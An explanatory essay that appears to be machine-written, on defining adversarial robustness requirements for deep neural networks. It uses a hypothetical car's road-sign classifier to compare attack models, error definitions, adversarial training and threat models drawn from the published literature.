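# The appropriate standard of adversarial robustness for deep neural networks

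## Adversarial examples and the parts of a robustness requirement

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The subject developed around deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Adjustable numbers called parameters, from thousands to billions of them, determine what each layer computes. Engineers use these networks for face recognition, malware detection and the vision of autonomous cars. Many of them fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that the network errs. In a common illustration, which also appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to the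 human eye.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named these inputs adversarial examples. They also found that one altered image often fools several networks, even ones with different architectures or training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for the effect and a fast way to make such images.

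How much robustness to require is a separate question with no settled answer. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, observed that researchers had not even agreed on what robustness to attack means. Anyone who writes a specification for a system containing a neural network, or judges whether a supplier has met one, still has to choose a standard.

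### How a small change produces a wrong answer

An imaginary carmaker mounts a camera behind the windscreen to read road signs. Software crops each sign out of the picture, and a neural network assigns the crop to one of 40 classes, including "stop" and "speed limit 45". The driving software then brakes or sets the speed. Each crop is 64 by 64 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so the network receives 12,288 numbers. Engineers usually rescale these to a range from 0 to 1.

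A network of this kind is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score as the label. Each possible crop is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the two top scores tie. A small change in pixel values may change the label of a crop near the boundary, but not the label of a crop deep inside the "stop" region.

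Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with parameters θ gives less probability to the true label y of the input x. (The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.) The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, or how fast the loss changes as each one changes, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

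The shifts can be tiny because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If no input may change by more than ε, the most damaging alteration moves each input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. For a linear sign classifier with 12,288 inputs, weights all of size 0.01 and ε of about 0.03, the shift is nearly 4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.035.

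Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of handwritten 3s and 7s by up to a quarter of their range, which left the digits legible to people but raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Deep networks are not linear, but many of their components behave almost linearly, and the same method made one deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of altered digits. These results fit the explanation that linearity causes adversarial examples, but they do not prove it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still call the origins of the phenomenon mysterious and propose a geometric account.

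### The attack problem

Written out, the attacker's task is an optimisation problem. Given an input x with true label y, find the alteration δ that will

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of δ, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. All inputs within distance ε of x make up the norm ball of radius ε around x. This ball is the usual perturbation set, the set of altered versions of an input that a requirement covers.

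The choice of norm determines which alterations a robustness requirement covers. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Salvatore and colleagues use L∞ with ε = 8/255, the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets every value rise or fall by at most 8 levels, about 3 per cent of the range. All 12,288 values of a road-sign crop may change at once, and if each changes by the full amount, the alteration has an L2 length of about 3.5. An L2 ball of that radius also contains crops in which four black pixels have turned white and nothing else has changed, which the L∞ ball excludes.

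Nobody can check such a ball image by image. Even with whole-number pixel values, a ball around one crop can hold 17 to the power of 12,288 images. Attackers therefore search it with the gradient. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the step by replacing the loss with its straight-line approximation near x. Over the L∞ ball, that approximation peaks at the original loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and the sign step reaches the peak. Real losses curve, so a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls any value that has strayed beyond ε back to the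 limit.

### Adversarial training and the two accuracies

The best-known defence builds the attack into the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over inputs and labels (x, y), of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack problem again. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the altered inputs instead of the originals. Each round of adversarial training attacks the current network, then adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

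In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of original and altered digits, which cut its error on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error near 90 per cent, so the improvement came from choosing harmful directions for the alterations. The 17.9 per cent counts only the errors that a one-step attack finds. A stronger attack on the same network that also tried that step would have found an error rate at least as high.

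This is why two measures of accuracy are necessary. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set. Because the set includes leaving the input unaltered, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be zero even when clean accuracy is high. Salvatore and colleagues examined a conventionally trained network with 94.78 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of zero.

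Clean accuracy can be measured in one pass over the test set, but robust accuracy is harder to measure. Suppose the sign classifier labels 970 of 1,000 test crops correctly and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 600 of those. The other 370 survived that attack, but a better one might succeed on some of them, so 37 per cent is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates provide a lower bound, because each one proves that no alteration in the perturbation set changes a given prediction. If the carmaker can certify 150 of the correctly labelled crops, robust accuracy is between 15 and 37 per cent.

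### The strict criterion

The most demanding standard is that there be no adversarial examples at all. Let X be the set of inputs the system may meet. The strict criterion then reads:

for every x in X with true label y, and for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = y.

A different perturbation set changes the condition on x′. Dreossi and colleagues also give a closely related requirement, common in work on formal verification, that the model make the same prediction for the altered input as for the original, f(x′) = f(x), whatever the true label.

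The min-max problem points towards this criterion. Mądry and colleagues say that a network whose adversarial loss is small for all allowed alterations is guaranteed to withstand every allowed attack. But their formula averages over inputs, whereas the criterion must hold for every x and every x′. A network that misclassifies an input gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average worst-case loss is 0.01, then at most about 1.4 per cent of inputs can have an adversarial example. A network with adversarial examples for 1.4 per cent of inputs would be excellent by current measures but would still fail the strict criterion. A network with 100 per cent robust accuracy on a test set might also fail, because the test set is only a sample of the signs the car will pass.

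### What "it shall be robust" leaves open

Suppose the carmaker's specification contains the line "The sign classifier shall be robust." One supplier adds random noise to a thousand crops and finds that the labels don't change. Another certifies a small L∞ ball around each crop. A third photographs signs in the rain. All three can claim to have complied, because the line does not specify what counts as an error, which inputs it covers, how much failure it allows, how a supplier shows compliance, or what the rest of the car must do when the classifier is wrong.

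A robustness requirement has to specify what counts as an error. If the network labels an altered crop "speed limit 45", whether that is a mistake depends on whether one compares the label with the network's earlier answer, the true label of the original crop, or what the altered crop now shows. The carmaker may also care far more about a stop sign mistaken for a speed limit than about a 45 mistaken for a 40.

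A robustness requirement must also state which attacker it covers. Lecture slides from the University of Washington report laboratory tests in which printed posters and graffiti-like markings on real signs were meant to make a classifier read "stop" as "speed limit 45" or a right-turn sign as "stop". Success rates ranged from about 67 to 100 per cent. A black sticker on a white letter changes some pixel values by nearly the full 255 levels, so a requirement limited to changes of 8/255 does not cover it. Conversely, a vandal with a sticker cannot change every pixel by a chosen amount between the camera and the network. A threat model defines the relevant attacker. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) follows a scheme in which the threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

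Engineers have a way to word requirements for conditions that involve no attacker, such as fog and dirt. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) attaches a list of operating conditions to a statement of performance. In its example, a vehicle must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing 50 metres away under all the listed conditions. The conditions come from a table of 22 camera faults and disturbances, such as lens scratches, low light and loose mountings. Eight of them, including lens scratches, have graded states (normal, low or high), and the other 14 have only two states. The same table lists malicious attacks only as present or absent. This format suits the sign classifier well, but engineers can't test the "present" state until the requirement specifies a perturbation set.

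A tolerance of "2 per cent failure" could mean at least two things: that 2 per cent of signs have an adversarial example in their perturbation set, or that, for any given sign, 2 per cent of randomly drawn alterations cause an error. Under the second meaning, a classifier could pass even if every sign had adversarial examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, favour the second kind of measure as more practical, because many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. This is less clearly true for signs that somebody has deliberately tampered with, because a competent attacker does not choose alterations at random.

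Evidence of compliance can mislead even when the other terms are clear. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, points out that gradient attacks work well in practice but aren't guaranteed to find the worst alteration. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, which is somewhat reassuring, though they granted that isolated worse points might exist. But when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, on 49 published defences, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and by more than 30 percentage points in eight, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). A carmaker that accepts attack results as evidence needs to state which attack was used and how hard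 the supplier tried.

Finally, the classifier is one component of a car. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which a learned pedestrian detector feeds a braking controller with fixed logic. The controller can follow its logic correctly and the car can still hit someone the detector missed. For road signs, the driving software could compare successive frames, consult a map of speed limits, or refuse to speed up based on a sign alone. A car with such checks can use a weaker classifier, provided the checks do not fail when the classifier does. Comparing frames, for example, does little against a sticker, because the sticker is still on the sign in the next frame.

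## Deciding what counts as an adversarial error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions of an adversarial error in the literature into three, according to what each compares the network's label with. Let h(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an input x, c(x) the true label, and x′ an altered version of x within the permitted distance r. Then x′ is an adversarial example

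- under the prediction-change definition, if h(x′) ≠ h(x);
- under the corrupted-instance definition, if h(x′) ≠ c(x);
- under the error-region definition, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Each definition yields an adversarial risk: the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one adversarial example within distance r.

The strict criterion, f(x′) = y, uses the corrupted-instance definition, while the version common in formal verification, f(x′) = f(x), uses prediction change. Like the strict criterion, Salvatore and colleagues' definition of robust accuracy compares the network's answer with the original input's true label, as does *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026). Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that researchers usually use prediction change to measure robustness around a single input, but the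 corrupted-instance definition to measure accuracy under attack. A supplier's certificates and accuracy figures may therefore be based on different definitions of error.

### When the definitions agree

All three definitions are equivalent under two assumptions. The first, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness, is that the network labels the original input correctly, so h(x) = c(x). The second, truth proximity, is that the alteration doesn't change the true label, so c(x′) = c(x). Truth proximity alone makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions equivalent, but prediction change matches them both only if initial correctness also holds. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) say in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. That is roughly right for small alterations of clear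 pictures, but both assumptions have exceptions that matter to the carmaker.

Initial correctness fails whenever the network makes an ordinary mistake. If it misreads 30 of 1,000 unaltered crops, all 30 count as failures under the corrupted-instance definition, because the attacker need not do anything. Under the prediction-change definition, a misread crop counts as a failure only if some alteration changes its predicted label, and it counts even if the new label is correct. Mu and Lim (2025) avoid this in *Get Global Guarantees* by defining adversarial examples only around correctly labelled inputs. But they point out that if the network misreads an input and correctly reads its neighbour, one could just as well call the original the adversarial example and the neighbour the starting point.

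Truth proximity fails where two classes lie close together. On a foggy evening, the digits on a 40 sign may be only 8 levels darker than their background. An attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 8 levels can lighten the 0 until it vanishes and darken background pixels to draw a 5. The picture then shows a 45 exactly as clear as the original 40. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the network must still call this picture "40". But if the camera had photographed a real 45 sign and recorded the same pixels, the network would have to call the picture "45", and no classifier can give the same pixels both labels.

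Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, found that an image's contrast is related to whether a change of a given size can alter what people see in it. They regard L∞ changes of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 photographs as imperceptible. At 16/255 some altered images look partly like another class, and at 32/255 many have changed class altogether.

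### A perfect classifier and a constant one

A one-dimensional example shows how much the definitions can differ. Let x be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The true label is "negative" below 0 and "positive" above it, and the attacker may move x by up to 0.2. The table gives the risks for a perfect classifier, one that switches labels slightly above 0, and one that labels everything "positive".

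| Classifier | Error without attack | Prediction-change risk | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (switches at 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Slightly off (switches at 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The attacker can push any input between −0.2 and 0.2 across the perfect classifier's boundary. These inputs fill 0.4 of a range of length 2, so the risk is 0.2 under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. The error-region risk is 0 because the classifier labels every perturbed input correctly. The constant classifier never changes its answer, so its prediction-change risk is 0. Its corrupted-instance risk is 0.5 because it is wrong about every negative original, which is half the inputs. Under the error-region definition, the attacker succeeds from every starting point below 0.2, since each is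 either already negative or close enough to be made negative. These points fill 1.2 of the range, so the risk is 0.6.

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count errors against a perfect classifier, and the prediction-change definition counts none against a classifier that ignores its input. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects pure consistency as a standard because a classifier that always predicts one class is completely consistent, but its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes. For a sign classifier with 40 equally common classes, that is 2.5 per cent.

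A subtler problem with the corrupted-instance definition is that no classifier here can get its risk below 0.2. For each x between 0 and 0.4, the attacker can move both x and x − 0.4 to their midpoint, x − 0.2. The classifier has to give a single answer there, and since the two original points have different labels, that answer is wrong for one of them. A specification that demanded a corrupted-instance risk of 0.1 would therefore be at fault, because no classifier could meet it. The definition also gives the perfect classifier the same risk as the one that switches at 0.1, which mislabels one input in twenty.

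Error-region risk ranks these three classifiers sensibly, but it can be much higher for a nearly perfect classifier than for a perfect one. If the switch moves from 0 to 0.001, the classifier errs on only 0.05 per cent of inputs, yet its error-region risk jumps from 0 to just over 0.2, because the attacker can reach the misclassified inputs from up to 0.2 away on either side. The bounds that Diochnos and colleagues prove for strings of bits depend on a high-dimensional form of the same effect.

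### A learning problem where the answers differ fivefold

Diochnos and colleagues also compared the definitions on rules that algorithms had learned. The inputs are random strings of 100 bits. The true label comes from a monotone conjunction, a rule that is true when every bit on a certain list equals 1 (for example, "bits 1, 5 and 8 are all 1"). The attacker flips bits, and robustness is the average number of flips needed to produce an adversarial example.

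One of the learning algorithms, FIND-S, starts with all 100 bits on its list. For each training example labelled "true", it removes the bits that are 0 in that example. It trained on 7,232 random strings. If the real list has 20 bits or more, a random string satisfies the rule at most about once in a million times, so the training set hardly ever contains a true example and the list keeps all 100 bits. The learned rule then outputs "false" for practically every string, and its average error is below one in 10,000.

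To make this rule output "true", the attacker must turn every 0 in the string into a 1, which takes about 50 flips. Prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness are therefore both about 50. But if the real list has 20 bits, the attacker can turn just the roughly ten zeros among those 20 into ones. The correct label becomes "true" while the learned rule still outputs "false", so the input is now misclassified. Error-region robustness is therefore about 10, a fifth of the value under the other two definitions.

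The theorems in the same work explain this gap. Let |h| be the number of bits on the learned list and |c| the number on the real one. Prediction-change robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^−|h|, whatever the real list is. Error-region robustness is infinite if the two lists match, and otherwise lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1. The definitions differ most when the learned list is much longer than the real one. With a different algorithm, which keeps at most 8 bits on its list, the three measures were nearly equal for real lists of 20 to 99 bits.

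Random bit strings are very different from photographs, so we should not expect a factor of five to carry over to road signs. The method of attack could well carry over, though. The attacker alters an input so that its correct label changes but the classifier's output stays the same.

### Networks that react too little

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for this fault in image classifiers. They call x′ an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label differs from that of x but the network's answer stays the same. To make such images, they built a network that discards no information until its last step, so they could run it backwards. Its final layer contains one score per class, plus many other values that are not used for classification. They took the class scores from one photograph and the other values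 from a second, and ran the network backwards from the combination. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in a conventional network, ResNet-152.

They trace the fault partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Minimizing it trains a network to find features that predict the label, but once a few features suffice, using the rest does not lower the loss further.

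Those images could change without limit. Defences can also make the problem worse inside a fixed perturbation set, which is more worrying for a requirement that specifies one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

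Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain the problem with requiring a network to give the same answer within a fixed radius of an image x. Let ε* be the size of the smallest alteration that changes the true label of x. If the radius is at most ε*, the network may still misread larger alterations that don't change what a human sees. If the radius exceeds ε*, the network has to keep its old answer for an image that now shows something else. For the foggy 40 sign, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels can produce a 45, while brightening the whole crop by 30 levels leaves it a 40. Any L∞ radius large enough to include the brightened 40 therefore also includes the 45.

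An over-invariant network can still do well on ordinary test data, as Tramèr and colleagues show with a small model. In their model, one feature, with the value +½ or −½, determines the true label. A second feature, with the value +1 or −1, agrees with the label almost all the time in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on that data and withstands changes of up to 0.99 to every feature. But a change of 0.6 to the first feature is enough to flip the true label, and the classifier's prediction does not change with it.

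The carmaker could have the same problem if nearly all its photographs of signs marked 45 came from one county that mounts them on yellow boards. A network that classified these signs by the board and ignored the digits would pass both the accuracy test and the robustness test. Experimental evidence also supports this concern. When people relabelled altered handwritten digits, the labels from more strongly defended networks tended to match theirs less often.

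### Redefining robust error

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. Part of the reduction may come from how adversarial errors are defined. When Addepalli and colleagues doubled the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training fell from 81.12 to 64.93 per cent. They attribute such drops to conflicting labels, as when an attack makes a frog look partly like a deer but the model is still trained to classify it as a frog. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) makes the argument more generally. If an alteration shifts the true label probabilities and the training set keeps the old label, the result is equivalent to adding wrong labels to the data.

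Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose to repair the training objective itself. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of label y given the input x, and q(y|x) the probability that the network assigns. The objective of Mądry and colleagues is then, in essence, to minimise

the average over x of [ the maximum over x′ in B(x) of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ],

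where B(x) is the perturbation set, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first. It is zero only if they are identical. Suppose 90 per cent of people read a faded crop as a 40, and only 70 per cent do so after it fades slightly more. This objective pushes the network to answer 90 per cent for both crops. A network that reproduced the true probabilities everywhere would be penalised, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox.

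Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, changes one symbol:

the average over x of [ the maximum over x′ in B(x) of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ].

The network should now answer 70 per cent for the more faded crop, and the true probabilities are the best possible solution. The definition of robustness no longer makes it conflict with accuracy.

Nobody knows p(y|x′) for real images, so one cannot train on SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues instead replace KL with a true distance metric and prove that SCORE then lies between |R − C| and R + C. Here R is the conventional robust error, and C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the perturbation set. Lowering R lowers the upper bound on SCORE. But once R drops below C, lowering it further raises the lower bound, because the network has become smoother than the true distribution.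 In a one-dimensional experiment where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at about the point where R fell below that value.

Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in existing training methods with squared error, whose square root is a distance. When they made this change to one method and clipped large loss values, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.47 to 83.75 per cent and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.14 to 49.57 per cent. The two accuracies still differed by 34 percentage points, and they acknowledge that a trade-off persists when training data are limited.

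The proposal changes less for someone writing a requirement than its title suggests. Requirements are usually written in terms of right and wrong labels, not probabilities, and SCORE written that way is the error-region risk. Pang and colleagues also assume that the most probable true label stays the same throughout the perturbation set, which makes the error-region and corrupted-instance risks equal, so they keep the usual test. Their method addresses cases like the faded sign, where people become less sure but still mostly read a 40, but it offers no new test for cases like the foggy sign, where the right answer changes.

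*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) adjusts the perturbation set instead. The network must keep its label constant around each input only as far as the best possible classifier would. In the one-dimensional example, that distance is 0.05 for an input at 0.05 and 0.7 for one at 0.7, and the perfect classifier has no adversarial errors. But applying this standard requires knowing what the best possible classifier would do, which is what the network is supposed to learn.

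### The problem of labelling altered inputs

The main objection to the error-region definition is similar. It requires the true label of the altered input, which is usually unknown. Wang and colleagues say that the definition is typically not measurable, and use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, makes the same choice for the same reason. Attacks generate thousands of new images during training, and Addepalli and colleagues note that labelling them all is too expensive.

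Some altered inputs may not have a true label. A noisy enough crop shows neither a 40 nor a 45. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives its ground-truth classifier an extra value, 0, for irrelevant or nonsensical inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues use a "garbage class". An extra class keeps the mathematics tidy, but someone still has to decide which crops belong in it.

If a distance measure placed every image with the same true label as x closer to x than every image with a different one, a suitable radius would never include a change of label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could label every new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

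Diochnos and colleagues answer the objection by separating the definition of an error from the method of estimating it. We can define adversarial risk by the error region and use the corrupted-instance figure as an approximation wherever truth proximity is plausible. This seems logically right to me, and it means the carmaker can judge whether the approximation is suitable by checking whether truth proximity is plausible.

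Evaluators can show human readers a sample of altered crops and count how often they see a different sign. This takes a few hundred labels rather than one for every image in the perturbation set.

The carmaker can also choose alterations whose true labels it knows in advance. For example, software can redraw a 40 sign as a 45, so the new label is already known. Addepalli and colleagues do something comparable with photographs. They create altered images that keep their label by penalizing differences from the original on a measure of perceptual similarity. They create images that change class by using large-radius attacks on the network they are training, because such attacks on robust networks tend to produce pictures that resemble the other class. They then use the network's own prediction in place of a human label, which is good enough for training but would be circular as evidence that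 the network is right.

Another definition counts only alterations that preserve the true label, as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) does. A perfect classifier then has no adversarial examples. In the one-dimensional example, the constant classifier's risk is 0.5 instead of 0.6, because the definition excludes positive inputs that the attacker can make negative without changing the classifier's output. It therefore does not capture excessive invariance. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) notes that this definition, the error-region version and the corrupted-instance version are equivalent if no permitted alteration changes a true label.

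### Matching the definition to the use

Prediction change is a suitable criterion when there are no labels, such as when checking whether a network's answer is stable on a crop that a car has just recorded. It should never be the only criterion, because a classifier that gives every input the same answer would pass. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) shows how to combine it with accuracy. Suppose a network labels 97 per cent of unaltered crops correctly, a random alteration of some kind changes its answer in at most 5 per cent of cases, and the same alteration changes the true label in at most 1 per cent. Then the network labels at least 97 − 5 − 1 = 91 per cent of the altered crops correctly.

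The corrupted-instance definition works for training and for benchmarks with small perturbation sets, where the original labels are available and almost always still apply. It also fits tasks that require recovering the original from a damaged copy, such as reading a sign through dirt. The error-region definition is the safest basis for claims about what is possible in principle, because under the other two definitions a conflict between accuracy and robustness may come from the definition itself. It is also the only one of the three that reliably counts an error when the sign itself has changed and the model still gives the old label.

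All three treat every wrong label alike. If the carmaker worries most about the network labeling stop signs as speed limit signs, it can add a cap on targeted errors, where the network gives one particular wrong label.

For the sign classifier, the first part of the requirement could read: "The network errs if its label for an altered crop differs from the sign that the altered crop shows." Where human readers agree that an alteration leaves the sign unchanged, the tester compares the network's answer with the original label. A separate set of crops, in which software has redrawn one sign as another, tests whether the network gives the new sign's label. The tester excludes crops that readers cannot agree on from both counts, and the specification must define how the car handles them. If a vandal has neatly repainted a 40 as a 45, "45" is the correct output for the classifier, although the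 legal limit is still 40. The car can get the legal limit only from a source outside the picture, such as a map of speed limits.

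## Choosing which altered inputs the requirement covers

After defining errors, the carmaker has to decide which alterations the requirement covers. That depends on the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most work on defences had skipped this step. Well over fifty papers assumed the same attacker, who receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly, as measured by a norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers had to keep their changes imperceptible, and found none. They sorted attackers into five classes according to the inputs those attackers may submit.

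| Constraint on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so little that people cannot tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Restreaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that must fool a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
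| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Attackers also differ in their goals and knowledge. Some want the network to output a particular wrong label, and others want any error. A white-box attacker knows the network's parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

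An attacker who alters a stop sign but wants drivers to still see a stop sign belongs in the second class. An attacker without that constraint can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light. A classifier can't recognize a sign that is covered or missing, so the rest of the car has to handle these attacks, as it must when the wind blows a sign over.

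An attacker can also leave inputs unaltered and look for ones the network already misclassifies, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences raise the error rate on unaltered inputs and so make this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument in the paper itself. He replied that an error count does not measure how easily an attacker can find and repeat the errors. For example, the images that the fast gradient sign method produces have zero volume in the space of images, yet most undefended networks misclassify them with very high probability.

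Goodfellow would instead weight clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. Surely far fewer road signs than that carry hostile stickers, so the carmaker should give up very little clean accuracy for robustness, unless errors under attack do much more harm than ordinary ones.

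### Norm balls

An L∞ ball models an attacker who can slightly change every pixel value in the stored image. Researchers usually set its radius by convention, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and often 4/255 for larger photographs, but the content of the image is a better guide. Changing each value by up to e levels can reduce the contrast between a sign's digits and their background by 2e, so a radius of 4/255 is enough to erase the digits on the foggy 40 sign, which have a contrast of 8 levels.

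The norm ball leaves out many changes that people barely notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes pixel values along a black-and-white edge by nearly their whole range. Gilmer and colleagues show that images at the same L2 distance from an original can look very different from one another.

A requirement set at a single radius, such as 8/255, also gives suppliers a strong incentive to tune their networks to that radius. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that robustness learned at one radius generalises poorly to others. Training at a large radius lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under small alterations, while training at a small radius did not protect against large ones.

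### Changes of geometry and weather

Rotations, warps, fog and snow model what happens between the sign and the camera. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) turned several of these into attacks. Their elastic attack shifts neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, up to a set distance. Their snow attack adjusts the intensity and direction of simulated snowflakes to mislead the network. The resulting flakes were fainter than those in heavy random snow but caused more errors.

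These attacks have no natural common unit, so Kang and colleagues set the range of sizes by their effects. The range starts at the largest size at which a network trained against the attack does about as well as an ordinary network does on clean images. It ends at the first size that either pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25 per cent or produces images that confuse people. They test at six sizes because a single size can mislead. One network they trained against L2 changes seemed to resist small elastic warps but failed against larger ones.

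No one controls how snow falls, so the worst possible snow is a stress test rather than a forecast. The carmaker may prefer to sample weather at random, which falls under probabilistic requirements. Tests on simulated weather also don't show whether the network can withstand someone using a sticker to fool it.

### Stickers and printed signs

A sticker changes a few pixels by any amount, and no norm ball describes this well. A 16-by-16-pixel sticker covers one sixteenth of the 64-by-64 crop. If it turns black pixels white, the change has an L2 length of about 27.7. An L2 ball of that radius also contains every image in which all 12,288 values have moved by a quarter of their range, or about 64 levels. In experiments by Addepalli and colleagues, changes half that large altered the class of many CIFAR-10 photographs.

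*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) proposed a simpler description, in which the attacker places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern. The size is limited because a large alteration would arouse suspicion. Most people take stickers on a stop sign for vandalism, but a printed poster over the whole sign looks highly suspicious. The description leaves out the effects of printing and changes of viewpoint, so its attacker is somewhat stronger than a real one.

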